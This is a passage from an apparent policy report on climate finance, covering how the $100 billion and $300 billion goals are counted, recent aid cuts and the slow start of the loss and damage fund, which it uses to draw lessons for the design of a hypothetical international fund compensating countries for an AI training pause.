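The last baseline is hardly a test, since every year's budget is new in that sense. The strictest is arguably unfair, because a country that has never reached 0.7 percent could triple its aid, spend the entire increase on sea walls and still get no credit. The second baseline seems the most sensible of the five because it tests whether the country is making a larger effort than before. Here the country is not, because the $1.3 billion rise in climate spending came out of aid that would have grown with the economy anyway.

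Donors can argue that their climate money was new even if their total aid stayed flat. Aid budgets are unpopular, and climate may have been the reason some parliaments didn't cut them. Nobody can prove or refute this, whatever baseline they use.

Recent aid cuts make the argument harder to sustain. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is linked to the German Green party, reports that aid fell by 23.1 percent in 2025 and expects it to fall further, according to News.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*. The foundation also says that aid makes up most of the public climate finance that developed countries provide. If the climate total holds up while aid shrinks, other aid will have taken the cuts, and a large part of the climate money will fail any test based on total aid. If the climate total falls as well, it will be fairly clear that climate finance was never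 protected from the politics of aid. In Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026), activists complain that developed countries celebrate their climate finance while cutting aid and raising military spending.

An AI pause fund would have the same problem if its donors paid from aid budgets. Its designers could avoid some of it by writing a baseline into the agreement, such as a clause requiring each payer to keep its other aid at a fixed share of national income. Compliance would be easy to check, but finance ministries would dislike the clause, which probably explains why the climate texts have nothing like it.

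### Nobody agreed what to count

Governments have not defined climate finance, and all these disputes would be smaller if they had. When Black-Layne asked in Bonn which definition the committee's technical team was using, the team answered that it had none of its own and drew on other people's reports. Its numbers come from the reports that countries file under the Paris Agreement, the OECD series and Oxfam. The UN's own work therefore uses a charity's recount alongside the figures that donors prefer. In June 2026 Oxfam sent the committee the latest edition of its estimates, *Climate Finance Short-Changed*, and the aid organisation CARE sent four reports, among them *Creative Accounting* and *Seeing Double*.

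The OECD defends its method as consistent with what Paris Agreement members decided about which funding sources and financial instruments donors should report. That is a reasonable defence of how it handles loans, guarantees and private money, but it doesn't settle which projects are climate projects. The OECD depends heavily on donors' reports for that.

A donor's aid agency tags each project according to whether climate is its main purpose, a secondary purpose or not a purpose. Most of the difficulty comes from projects where climate is a secondary purpose. Suppose a donor lends $200 million for a coastal road, and $20 million of that pays for larger drains and a raised roadbed to cope with heavier floods. Counting only the extra cost of dealing with climate change would give $20 million, but donors rarely do this. Some count a fixed share of any project with a secondary climate purpose,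 often 40 or 50 percent, and would report $80 million or $100 million. Others count the whole loan and would report $200 million. Donors can therefore report figures that differ by a factor of ten without lying.

Officials have an incentive to tag projects generously because this helps their government meet its pledge, and a recipient has little to gain by objecting to a road it wants. Labelling a project with no real connection to climate as climate finance is more embarrassing, but a generous rule applied to thousands of ordinary roads and water systems could plausibly inflate the total more. The same road can also be counted twice if two institutions finance it and each reports the whole cost. Alothimin asked the committee to guard against double counting and to compare how different developed countries report.

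Because there is no definition, the two sides also disagree about what the committee may conclude. Sho Ikeda of Japan pointed out that the OECD had found the target reached in 2022 and argued that the committee should only track the flow of money, not analyse how donors share the burden. Ali Waqas Malik of Pakistan answered that only one source had found the goal met and that "no uniform methodology" exists. He wanted the report to record that there is no consensus on accounting and leave out any political message.

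Malik's position is accurate, but it has a drawback for recipients. If no method is authoritative, the committee cannot declare the goal either met or missed. A finding that donors fell short in 2020 also rests on the OECD's count, so the blocs that cite those shortfalls are using figures they otherwise reject. They can do so consistently only by treating the OECD figures as an upper limit, because donors who fell short on their own generous count also fell short on any stricter one.

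Another dispute is whether delivering the sum alone meets the goal. The full goal is to mobilise $100 billion a year "to address the needs of developing countries", in the context of meaningful emissions cuts and transparency. The committee's draft has sections on needs, emissions cuts and transparency. The EU's member, Apollonia Miola, said the committee had no mandate to assess needs, since another UN report does that, and Germany's member objected to how strongly the draft covered them. The goal obviously falls short of those needs. An expert group estimated in 2022 that developing countries other than China would need $1 trillion a year in outside finance by 2030. But negotiators chose $100 billion as a round political figure, so donors that deliver it have kept their promise, even though it was too small. Rebecca Thissen of Climate Action Network called the 2022 result "an unambitious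 objective with an outrageous delay".

### The 2024 total, counted seven ways

The last table applies these rules to 2024, the most recent year with data and the donors' best. BSS/AFP (2026) reported $101.6 billion in public finance, made up of $68.5 billion in loans, $29.7 billion in grants and about $3.4 billion in other forms. The rows for grants and gifts leave out these other forms. The two middle rows assume that 40 percent or 20 percent of the average loan was a gift, roughly the range between a cheap loan and a more expensive one in the example above.

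Without private money and export credits, donors still met the goal in 2024 but not in 2022, when public finance was $91.6 billion. By this count they first met it in 2023, three years late. If loans count only for their grant element, no plausible assumption brings the total near $100 billion. The table has no row for new and additional money because any figure would depend on a baseline that governments have never chosen.

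| Counting rule | 2024 total | Above $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at face value (the OECD's rule) | $136.7 billion | Yes |
| The same, without export credits | $132.1 billion | Yes |
| Public finance only, at face value | $101.6 billion | Yes |
| Everything at face value, in 2009 dollars | about $94 billion | No |
| Grants, plus 40 percent of loans | $57.1 billion | No |
| Grants, plus 20 percent of loans | $43.4 billion | No |
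| Grants only | $29.7 billion | No |

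## The $300 billion goal agreed at COP29

In Paris in 2015, governments promised to set a successor to the $100 billion goal before 2025. They left this until the last conference before the deadline, COP29 in Baku, Azerbaijan, and adopted the new goal early on 24 November 2024, after the talks overran. Diplomats call it the New Collective Quantified Goal. It replaced the old goal in 2026, according to Climate Home News' *Fractious COP29 lands $300bn climate finance goal, dashing hopes of the poorest* (2024).

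### What governments agreed

Paragraph 8 of UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024), the text that the conference president put forward for adoption, sets a goal of "at least USD 300 billion per year by 2035" for climate action in developing countries, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". In Copenhagen, developed countries had committed themselves to mobilise the money, but in Baku the whole conference set the goal without specifying how much of it developed countries must provide. As in Copenhagen, no country was assigned its own share.

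Public and private money both count, as they did under the old goal, and the text does not exclude loans. Under that goal, the OECD credited developed countries with only their share of development banks' climate finance, about 70 percent, but in Baku governments recognised a "voluntary intention" to count all of it, including the part backed by capital from countries such as China and India.

Governments also encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily, and said this would not affect their status as recipients. They did not make clear whether such contributions count toward the $300 billion. Gabbatiss (2024), in *Why the $300bn climate-finance goal is even less ambitious than it seems*, a Carbon Brief analysis, assumes they can. Bomzan and Raman (2024), in *Weak finance mobilisation goal of USD 300 billion per year by 2035*, written for Third World Network, point out that the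 paragraph on voluntary contributions is not linked to the one that sets the goal.

The $300 billion target applies only to 2035, so donors could hold their climate finance flat until 2034 without breaking any promise. The UN finance committee will report on progress every two years from 2028, and governments will review the decision in 2030. If the OECD keeps publishing its figures about two years after the year they cover, nobody will know until about 2037 whether donors met the goal.

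In paragraph 7, governments call on "all actors" to work together towards a much larger figure of $1.3 trillion a year by 2035, using all public and private sources, but no government owes any part of it.

A smaller target applies specifically to public money. Governments agreed to "pursue efforts" to at least triple the UN climate funds' yearly payments from their 2022 level by 2030. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) gives this as a rise from $1.9 billion to $5.7 billion, less than 2 percent of the $300 billion goal.

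The decision acknowledges the need for grants but sets no amount for them. It also leaves out the phrase "new and additional". The Center for Global Development's *The $300 Billion COP-Out* calls the omission a red flag. The Center's earlier analysis of the old goal found that at least a third of the money came from redirecting or relabelling existing finance.

### What developing countries asked for

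Developing countries wanted $1.3 trillion a year from developed countries, with at least $600 billion of it as public money. The final text kept the $1.3 trillion figure but dropped the demand that developed countries provide it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that the least developed countries asked for $220 billion a year for themselves. That was about nine times what they received in 2023 and 2024, and nearly three quarters of the final goal.

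Part of the dispute was over which articles of the Paris Agreement applied to the new goal. Under Article 9.1, developed countries "shall provide" money to developing ones. Under Article 9.3, they "should continue to take the lead in mobilizing" it. According to Bomzan and Raman, the United States placed the goal under Article 9.3 and regarded it as voluntary, since the article uses "should". Developing countries thought both articles applied. The decision reaffirms Article 9 as a whole, so each side could keep its reading, but the decision's phrase "taking the lead" follows the wording of Article 9.3.

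For most of the conference, developed countries refused to name a figure, arguing that the amount depended on who would contribute and what would count. The COP29 Presidency published the first number, $250 billion, in a draft on 22 November, the scheduled last day, and said it reflected the developed countries' submission. Several developing countries called this a joke. Negotiators for the small island states and the least developed countries walked out, partly because the draft guaranteed them no minimum share. The final text didn't guarantee one either, but it raised the figure to $300 billion and promised further work on the $1.3 trillion. Bomzan and Raman describe this as an effort to bring the two groups back.

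The president then declared the decision adopted before India could speak. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, said the adoption had been "stage managed" and the sum was "abysmally poor", according to Mongabay India's *COP29 ends with a 300 billion promise overshadowed by distrust and discontent* (2024). Chatterjee and Raman (2024) report in *Poor Deal on New Finance Goal Bull-Dozed Through at COP29* that she also called the deal "an optical illusion". Bolivia, Nigeria and Cuba backed her, as did Malawi, which spoke for the least developed countries.

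India also objected specifically to counting all of the development banks' lending toward the goal. India is a shareholder in those banks, so the clause would make it a contributor to a goal that it thought developed countries should meet. It had asked the presidency to delete the clause, without success. Four countries had blocked formal adoption in Copenhagen, but India objected after the gavel came down, and the decision stood.

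Some developing countries, including India, indicated that they would make their next emissions plans less ambitious as a result. A country that felt cheated over an AI pause could respond similarly by resuming training. That could do more damage, because one country's weaker emissions plan has a limited effect, while a single defector could undo a pause.

The donors' main defence was that the division between payers and recipients, drawn in 1992, no longer made sense. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called it "a matter of fairness" that everyone able to contribute should do so (Fortune, 2024). His argument has some merit, since China announced in Baku that it had provided and mobilised more than $24.5 billion for climate projects in other developing countries since 2017, which puts it on a level with many developed countries.

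But this argument supports a larger goal, since more payers should be able to raise more money. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Gabbatiss that developed countries had wanted China to be a donor but did not equally want to contribute more themselves. Michai Robertson, who negotiated for the small island states, called including developing countries' existing money an "accounting trick".

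Politics also limited what donors would offer. Donald Trump had won re-election a few weeks earlier, and several European governments were already cutting aid. Even critics of the deal at the Center for Global Development concede that it might reinforce existing plans before a hostile American administration took office. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, called the goal an insurance policy for humanity but warned that it "only works if the premiums are paid in full, and on time", according to Climate Home News.

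### How much of the goal was new

Donors presented the goal as a tripling of the old $100 billion target, which they had already passed. Reaching $300 billion in 2035 from the 2024 total of $136.7 billion requires growth of about 7.4 percent a year. The total grew by about 11 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, but by only 3 percent in 2024.

None of these rates allows for inflation, and neither does the goal.

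| Inflation per year | $300 billion in 2035, in 2024 dollars | Real growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 billion | 7.4 percent |
| 2 percent | $241 billion | 5.3 percent |
| 3 percent | $217 billion | 4.3 percent |

Some campaigners assumed 5 percent inflation, which cuts the value of the $300 billion goal to $175 billion in 2024 dollars, but US prices rose only about half as fast between 2009 and 2024. With both goals in 2024 dollars, the new one is 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as the old $100 billion goal.

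Much of the increase was already expected before COP29. Analysts from NRDC, the think tanks ODI and ECCO, and the campaign group Germanwatch added up what governments and development banks had promised, and estimated that climate finance from developed countries would reach $197 billion in 2030. The table compares their estimate, as reported by Gabbatiss, with the OECD's figures for 2024, in billions of dollars. The 2024 figure in the third row includes some other multilateral bodies as well as the climate funds.

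| Source | 2024 | 2030, on promises made before Baku |
|---|---|---|
| Governments directly, with export credits | 48.5 | 50 |
| Development banks, developed countries' share | 50.5 | 84 |
| Climate funds | 7.2 | 5 |
| Private money mobilised | 30.5 | 58 |
| Total | 136.7 | 197 |

Development banks and private investors supply all the net growth. During the conference's first week, the banks pledged $120 billion a year to low- and middle-income countries by 2030, and 70 percent of that is $84 billion. The private figure is much less certain. It assumes that public money will draw in nearly twice as much private investment as in 2024, and private investment was the part that fell short in 2020.

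The new counting rule also makes the goal easier to reach without giving recipients any more money. If the development banks' full $71.3 billion had counted in 2024, the total would have been $157.5 billion, and the growth needed to reach the goal would fall from 7.4 percent a year to 6 percent. The same analysts arrived at $265 billion by 2030 when they also counted developing countries' direct contributions and the private money linked to their share of the banks.

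The Center for Global Development used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers assumed that climate finance would keep pace with 3 percent inflation and 1.9 percent real growth in donors' national income. Starting from the 2022 total, that gives about $220 billion in 2035. Starting from the 2024 total, it gives about $233 billion, which is $67 billion short of the goal. They thought that planned reforms at the World Bank and other lenders could supply most of the difference.

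Joe Thwaites of NRDC, who worked on the $197 billion estimate, concluded that donors could meet the goal with "little to no additional budgetary effort". Governments agreed to a large number when most of it could come from bank lending, private investment and a change in how finance is counted. They refused to set a figure for money from their own budgets, which compensation for an AI pause would require.

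These estimates date from late 2024, however, and they assumed that governments' direct contributions would hold steady at about $50 billion a year.

### Aid cuts since Baku

Aid fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, the largest fall on record, to $174.3 billion, according to OECD (2026). Aid to the least developed countries fell by 25.8 percent. Germany, France, Japan, Britain and the United States accounted for 93 percent of the overall decline, and the United States alone for 70 percent. These five countries and the EU have provided around 90 percent of governments' direct climate finance.

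In April 2026 the OECD projected that aid would fall a further 5.8 percent that year, as reported in African Business' *OECD data shows brutal drop in development assistance* (2026). By June it had raised the projected fall to 6.9 percent. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) puts aid in 2028 at 9.9 percent below its 2025 level. Together with the 2025 cut, that would leave aid about 31 percent below its 2024 level.

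The true fall in aid could be larger. Only 23 of 34 donors answered the OECD's survey, and where the OECD had no budget plans to use, it assumed that aid would stay at the same share of national income. The 2025 cut also exceeded the OECD's projection from a year earlier.

Aid cuts don't translate exactly into climate finance cuts, but donors have mostly stopped saying what they plan to spend. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that new multi-year pledges of public money come to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. Britain was the only large donor to have made a new pledge, while Germany, France and Japan had announced nothing. Donors can spend without a pledge, and Germany is still spending billions. But the earlier pledges were a fairly good guide to spending, since governments' direct climate finance in 2024 was broadly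 in line with what they had promised.

In March 2026 Britain cut its climate finance pledge to about £6 billion over three years, or £2 billion a year, from £11.6 billion over five years, or £2.3 billion a year. Carbon Brief calculated that the new pledge is about 30 percent lower after inflation, and about 50 percent lower with the effect of looser accounting rules also removed. *Великобритания реже климатичното финансиране за развиващите се страни заради военни разходи*, from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, summarises the calculation and links the cut to higher military spending. NRDC wrote in July that every country with a new pledge had increased its funding, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

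In May 2026 Britain also halved its 2023 pledge of £1.6 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the largest of the UN climate funds. Britain had signed contribution agreements, so the fund had planned its budget around the money. American pledges to the fund had lapsed too, but the United States had never signed for the full amount. The British cut is more worrying for anyone designing an AI pause fund, because it shows that even a donor in good standing can reduce a signed pledge after three years.

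Germany has moved from grants towards loans. It had promised €6 billion a year from its budget and spent €6.1 billion in 2024. In 2025 it spent €4.7 billion, according to taz's *Bundesregierung bricht 6-Milliarden-Versprechen*. Over the same year, climate loans from its state development banks rose from €4.6 billion to €5.15 billion, so the combined total fell by only 8 percent while budget spending fell by 23 percent. The budget figure already includes what the government spends on subsidising the loans.

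The change also affects what the money can pay for. Germany divided its budget money equally between cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, but 84 percent of the loans went to cutting emissions. Jan Kowalzig of Oxfam warned that a continued shift towards loans would leave less for adaptation.

The development banks are doing much better. Their climate finance for low- and middle-income countries rose by 21 percent in 2025 to a record $103 billion, which puts the $120 billion pledge for 2030 within reach. This count is broader than the OECD's. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, the World Bank dropped its target of devoting 45 percent of its finance to projects with climate benefits. Other shareholders kept its climate plan and the separate targets for its lending arms.

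So donors could plausibly meet the $300 billion goal while spending less of their own money. If governments' direct climate finance fell as fast as the OECD expects aid to fall, it would drop from $43.9 billion in 2024 to about $30 billion in 2028, in 2024 prices. The banks' planned growth would more than offset that drop.

The official figures also mostly record commitments, which exceed payments. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) matched project records to payments and could trace only $60.4 billion paid in 2024, compared with the $101.6 billion in public finance that the OECD reported. Of the difference, $11.9 billion did not appear in donors' project records. The other $29.2 billion was the amount by which new commitments exceeded payments that year, and about half of it was money that donors should still pay later.

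The $60.4 billion is best read as a minimum, since four development banks do not publish their payments for individual projects and some untraced money may have arrived. Even so, reported finance has exceeded traced payments in every year since 2020. Rivera and colleagues also found that 64 percent of governments' direct climate finance in 2024 came from countries that have since cut aid or plan to, so some later payments may be at risk.

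### Belém and Antalya

The promised work on the $1.3 trillion became the "Baku to Belém Roadmap", which the Azerbaijani and Brazilian presidencies published for COP30 in Belém in November 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *COP30*, the roadmap is presented as a "coherent reference framework" and lists possible actions in areas including grants, cheap loans and private finance. It does not divide the cost among countries.

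Down To Earth's *COP30* reports an independent expert group's estimate that developing countries other than China need $3.2 trillion a year in climate investment by 2035, with $1.3 trillion of it from abroad. In the group's breakdown, foreign private finance would supply $300 billion to $700 billion, and development banks would lend $50 billion to $75 billion on easy terms. The low end of the private range is about ten times the private finance that donors mobilised in 2024, though the group counts a wider category of finance.

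Jacobs, in *Making progress on climate finance*, writes that very few finance ministers attended the two meetings meant for them, and that most countries sent officials, some of them fairly junior. The roadmap was not well received in the climate talks either. Finance ministries that treat a process as optional are unlikely to budget for its recommendations.

In Belém, governments also agreed to triple finance for adaptation by 2035. The least developed countries had wanted a grants-only target, but developed countries placed the promise "in the context of" the $300 billion goal, which also covers loans and private money. Negotiators then removed the baseline year, as Carbon Brief's *Why COP30's tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems* points out. Tripling the 2019 level would give about $56 billion a year, tripling the 2024 level about $104 billion, and tripling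 the $40 billion or so that donors were supposed to reach in 2025 would give $120 billion.

Developing countries went to COP31 in Antalya in November 2026 hoping to fix the target at $120 billion. Shortly before the conference, according to Mint, Hoekstra had said that talk of new money, at least from the EU, was "dead in the water". The EU and its member states reported €32.3 billion in climate finance for 2025, according to News.at, so European money had not stopped when he ruled out further promises.

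Governments left Antalya without settling the $120 billion figure, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The presidency's proposed "Antalya Pact" mentioned Article 9.1 and would have postponed the baseline question until 2027. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours, so its finance provisions were not adopted. Some coverage, including Business Today's *COP31 promises to triple adaptation finance by 2035*, wrongly treated them as agreed.

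Donors also pledge directly to the Adaptation Fund, which finances projects such as flood protection and has a target of $300 million a year. It raised $134.93 million in Belém, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. In Antalya it raised $50.2 million, more than half of it from Spain. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*.

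## The loss and damage fund

The UN-backed Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage is the nearest thing in climate finance to a compensation fund. "Loss and damage" is the negotiators' term for climate harm that neither emissions cuts nor adaptation has prevented, such as a flood that destroys a village. Most climate finance pays for something new, like a solar farm or a sea wall, but this fund is meant to help countries after they have lost something, as an AI pause fund would. Governments agreed to create it in November 2022, and four years later no recipient had received any money from it.

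### Why donors would not call it compensation

Developed countries resisted a loss and damage fund for many years. Donors choose how much aid to give, whereas compensation depends on the harm done and each state's share of the blame. Developed countries emitted much of the greenhouse gas now in the atmosphere, so accepting liability could have exposed them to claims with no obvious limit. According to Climate Funds Update, which tracks climate funds, they also argued that an existing "mosaic" of institutions was already doing a lot.

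Developed countries were slow to make concessions on loss and damage. The 1992 climate convention does not explicitly mention it. In 2013 governments set up the Warsaw International Mechanism, which mainly shares knowledge about managing climate risks and has no financing arm. In 2015 vulnerable countries won a separate article on loss and damage in the Paris Agreement, Article 8. In exchange, they accepted paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision, which states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Developed countries also kept loss and damage out of their duty to provide climate finance under Article 9.

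The exclusion stops a country from basing a claim on Article 8, but it does not settle whether other international law makes large emitters liable. Developing countries and some lawyers still argue that helping countries after climate disasters is a legal duty, and AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026) notes that courts are increasingly ruling on states' climate obligations.

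At COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022, governments agreed to create the fund and repeated that such arrangements "do not involve liability or compensation". A committee of 24 members, 14 of them from developing countries, then spent a year designing it. Developing countries wanted the fund to be able to spend at least $100 billion a year from the start. Developed countries replied that the fund's size was outside the committee's mandate, and the final text contains no figure. Governments unexpectedly adopted the design on the opening day of COP28 in Dubai in 2023.

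The fund's *Status of resources* (FRLD, 2025) repeats the rule on who pays, in which governments urged developed countries to keep providing support and encouraged others to provide it, "on a voluntary basis". Donors apply "on a voluntary basis" to all contributors, while the Arab Group applies it only to developing countries. Neither reading creates an enforceable duty, because urging is only a request. The Green Climate Fund's founding document, from 2011, was firmer. Under it, that fund "will receive financial inputs from developed country Parties", whereas the loss and damage fund merely "is able to receive contributions from a wide variety of sources".

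An AI pause fund would be compensation by definition, which is what donors refused here. They might object less to compensating for a pause, because climate harm came partly from their own emissions, whereas a state that paid Taiwan for unsold chips would admit no wrongdoing. But a donor that promises to cover someone else's losses still gives up control over how much it pays, and donors would have the same worry about a pause fund.

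### Pledges and payments

At COP28, 18 countries and the European Union pledged $661 million. Italy, France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates together promised 63 percent of it. The table shows the largest donors' total pledges since then and what they had paid by February 2026, in millions of dollars. Climate Funds Update compiled the figures. Small differences between pledges and full payments come from exchange rates.

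| Donor | Pledged | Paid | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 108.9 | 0 | No signed agreement |
| France | 108.9 | 53.1 | No signed agreement |
| Germany | 100.0 | 98.2 | Nothing owed |
| United Arab Emirates | 100.0 | 15.0 | Signed, unpaid |
| United Kingdom | 50.6 | 52.2 | Nothing owed |
| Spain | 44.9 | 44.0 | Nothing owed |
| Australia | 34.1 | 11.1 | Signed, unpaid |
| Austria | 27.7 | 15.9 | Signed, unpaid |
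| Ireland | 27.3 | 28.1 | Nothing owed |
| European Union | 27.1 | 0 | No signed agreement |
| Denmark | 25.5 | 24.7 | Nothing owed |
| Norway | 25.0 | 25.0 | Nothing owed |
| Sweden | 22.0 | 5.3 | Signed, unpaid |
| Japan | 20.0 | 15.0 | Signed, unpaid |
| United States | 17.5 | 17.6 | Nothing owed |

Italy, the Emirates and France accounted for about 71 percent of the unpaid money. The Emirates had signed an agreement for their full pledge, and paying in instalments is common. But Italy and the EU still had not signed agreements more than two years after the Dubai summit, and Italy, whose pledge tied with France's as the largest, had paid nothing.

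The United States paid its full pledge of $17.5 million. This was less than 3 percent of the COP28 total and about a sixth of what the Emirates promised, although the climate convention treats the Emirates as a developing country. The United States had pledged nothing more by February 2026, and the October 2025 list of board members in UNFCCC's *Report of the Board of the Fund* (2025) includes no American.

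The next table tracks the whole fund. The first row comes from a statement by developing-country board members in Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap* (2025), the second from the UNFCCC report, and the third from Climate Funds Update (2026). The last row uses the World Bank's latest trustee report, as described in Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (Third World Network, 2026).

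| Date | Pledged | In the fund | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $789 million | $348 million | 44 percent |
| September 2025 | $790 million | $398 million | 50 percent |
| March 2026 | $817 million | $446 million | 55 percent |
| July 2026 | $822 million | $474 million | 58 percent |

The share is rising partly because donors are paying and partly because they are pledging little new money. New pledges came to about $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. In July 2026, donors had signed agreements for $128 million that they had not yet paid, and had pledged another $197 million without signing agreements. The World Bank expected donors to pay about $48 million more in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028. These payments would almost exactly equal the signed amount, so the unsigned pledges apparently have no payment date.

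Press reports can make the fund look richer than it is. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* gives "total grant contributions" of $629.7 million in March 2026. That figure almost certainly counts signed agreements rather than money received, since the newspaper lists $100 million from the Emirates.

Even the $474 million includes $26.7 million in promissory notes that the fund has not cashed. Richard Sherman, South Africa's board member, warned in July against "spending what we actually don't have". The World Bank's representative replied that the notes are legally binding and as good as cash. Sherman cited trouble with such notes elsewhere, which Palmuu takes as a reference to Britain's cut to its Green Climate Fund pledge. The Bank is probably right about the notes, but Sherman's caution is understandable when a signed pledge has just lost half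 its value.

All these sums are tiny compared with the losses. The developing-country board members estimated economic damage at about $395 billion in 2025, and donors' total pledges since 2023 equal about 0.2 percent of that. Richards and colleagues (2023), quoted by Climate Funds Update, estimate that developing countries will lose $447 billion to $894 billion a year by 2030, so total pledges equal 0.09 to 0.18 percent of one such year. The estimates are very rough, and Climate Funds Update also cites the same research for a figure of up to $670 billion in 2030. But even if the estimates were ten times too high, the fund could cover only a few percent of one year's losses.

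Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* reports on an open letter in which 200 organisations ask for the fund to receive $50 billion a year from 2027, about 60 times the total pledged so far, and $400 billion a year by 2035.

### A $250 million trial

In April 2025 the board agreed to start with $250 million in grants. Members from rich countries had pushed the figure down from about $300 million, according to Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*. Each request could be for $5 million to $20 million, and the board reserved at least half the money for small island states and the least developed countries. The rich countries also wanted to use instruments other than grants, and they got a clause that allows the fund to combine the grants with other kinds of finance later.

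The call for requests opened in December 2025 and closed on 15 June 2026. FRLD (2026) reported 176 requests from 119 countries, worth about $2.8 billion, or just over 11 times the start-up sum on offer. In July the board raised that sum to $342 million, which would pay for about 21 requests, or one in eight, at the average of $15.9 million each.

The $2.8 billion requested is a poor measure of need and could be too high or too low. Countries knew that most applicants would fail and had little reason to ask for less than they could justify. But the $20 million ceiling stopped them from asking for what a major disaster costs, and some countries may not have had the staff to apply. The figure does show that governments want the money enough to apply for it.

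The secretariat judged requests from Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti ready for a decision in July, but the board put off all approvals until December. Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) reports that almost 100 requests had arrived on the last day and nobody had reviewed most of them. Harjeet Singh, who runs the Fill the Fund campaign, said the four would have taken about 30 percent of the original $250 million. Board members did not want to commit so much before they had seen the competing requests. The delay is defensible as fairness to the other 115 countries, though the four had to wait another five months.

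Much of the earlier delay concerned the World Bank. Developed countries had insisted that the Bank host the fund, arguing that this would get it running faster and attract more money. Developing countries feared that it would make the fund less accountable to the UN climate process. The board wanted to be able to pay grants directly into governments' budgets, but the Bank's rules for funds it hosts complicated this, and the board had to negotiate ways round them. ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) blames much of the delay on the Bank's arrangements.

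ActionAid opposed the choice of host, so it is not neutral, and any new fund needs time to hire staff and write rules. Still, later events have given little support to either of the donors' arguments. The fund opened its first call two years after its adoption in Dubai, and new pledges shrank. An AI pause fund that used an existing bank to start faster could run into the same problem if its designers promised a way of paying that the bank's rules did not allow.

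### Nepal tests the fund

In August 2026, rock and ice collapsed from a glacier near Nepal's border with China and sent a flood down the Bhote Koshi and Trishuli rivers. Down To Earth's *Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million for Nepal floods* (2026) reports at least 1,451 dead and 5,745 missing. On 31 August, Nepal asked the fund's board for a special decision because the call for requests had closed in June.

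The board held its first emergency meeting on 22 October, more than seven weeks later. It provisionally set aside $20 million for Nepal, the first money it had reserved for a particular country, and $1.6 million for oversight fees. The $20 million is the most any country can request at once, and about 0.4 percent of the $4.77 billion that a Nepalese government assessment estimated recovery would cost. Some reports give 0.7 percent because they compare the grant with an early damage estimate.

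Nepal has not received the money and must first submit a full proposal. Hindustan Times expected the board to consider the proposal in December, while AFP reported that the process had no firm timeline. In September the United States had announced $31 million for Nepal's recovery outside the fund, more than the board later promised from 27 contributors' money. The announcement doesn't show that the United States has paid, but the comparison shows why a donor that wants influence or credit may prefer to give directly.

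The board then disagreed about whether the decision set a precedent. Jan Dusik of the European Union said it was "not a precedent", though the board could learn from it. Pakistan's Ali Tauqeer Sheikh told him not to "define the boundaries for learning". Rich countries accepted a single payment to one country after a disaster with thousands of victims, but they did not want a rule obliging the fund to pay after the next disaster.

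Donors to an AI pause fund would face a similar choice. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, claims would arise when inspectors halted a project. A country could rely on compensation only if the halt triggered payment automatically. If a board decided each claim, countries would have to accept the pause without knowing whether they would be paid.

### The argument in Antalya

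The fund's board takes guidance from the yearly COP conference. At COP31 in November 2026, the EU, Canada, Britain and New Zealand wanted to give it none, according to *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026). The EU said the founding decision already contained enough guidance. New Zealand thought it premature to add instructions before the board had approved any requests.

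The first of developing countries' two demands was a procedure for paying quickly. An early draft asked the board to give this priority and to consider triggers that would release money after an extreme event. The Arab Group and the Philippines wanted explicit wording, and China wanted a deadline, so that the next disaster would not need another emergency meeting. The EU called this "micro-managing" the board. The final text only encourages the board to draw lessons from the start-up phase, including its response to Nepal.

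The other demand was for a clearer duty to pay. The least developed countries backed a paragraph calling on developed countries for new, substantial and predictable grants. The Arab Group wanted the text to cite the Dubai sentence urging developed countries to provide support. The EU and Canada objected, saying that negotiators were trying to shorten the text, and Switzerland wanted the text to refer to money from all sources. The Arab Group said it was "puzzled" that wording already agreed in Dubai had become so sensitive. In the end, negotiators dropped even a milder sentence recognising the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

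The objection to micro-managing the board is partly reasonable, because developing countries hold 14 of its 26 seats and can raise the issue of quick payment there. But the objection does not explain the refusal to repeat an agreed sentence, which would have given the board no new instructions. The simplest explanation is that donors expect a fundraising round soon and do not want new text about what they owe before it begins.

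### Starting small and running out

Donors mainly defend the fund's size by arguing that a new institution should prove itself before it grows. Jean-Christophe Donnellier, the French official who then co-chaired the board, said in FRLD's *The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage Launches Call* (2025) that the first call "aims to test, learn, and shape" the long-term model. His Norwegian successor, Georg Børsting, told AFP before Antalya that no fund could cover every request alone, and that where this one can make a difference "remains to be seen". AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reports that his co-chair from the Dominican Republic, Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez, agreed that the fund cannot act as an emergency service.

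Rich states have a better case than campaigners acknowledge for withholding further contributions. The fund held $474 million in July and had made no grants, so its own procedures, not a shortage of cash, had kept money from recipients until then. A finance minister could reasonably ask why governments should give the fund more money when it had not yet distributed any.

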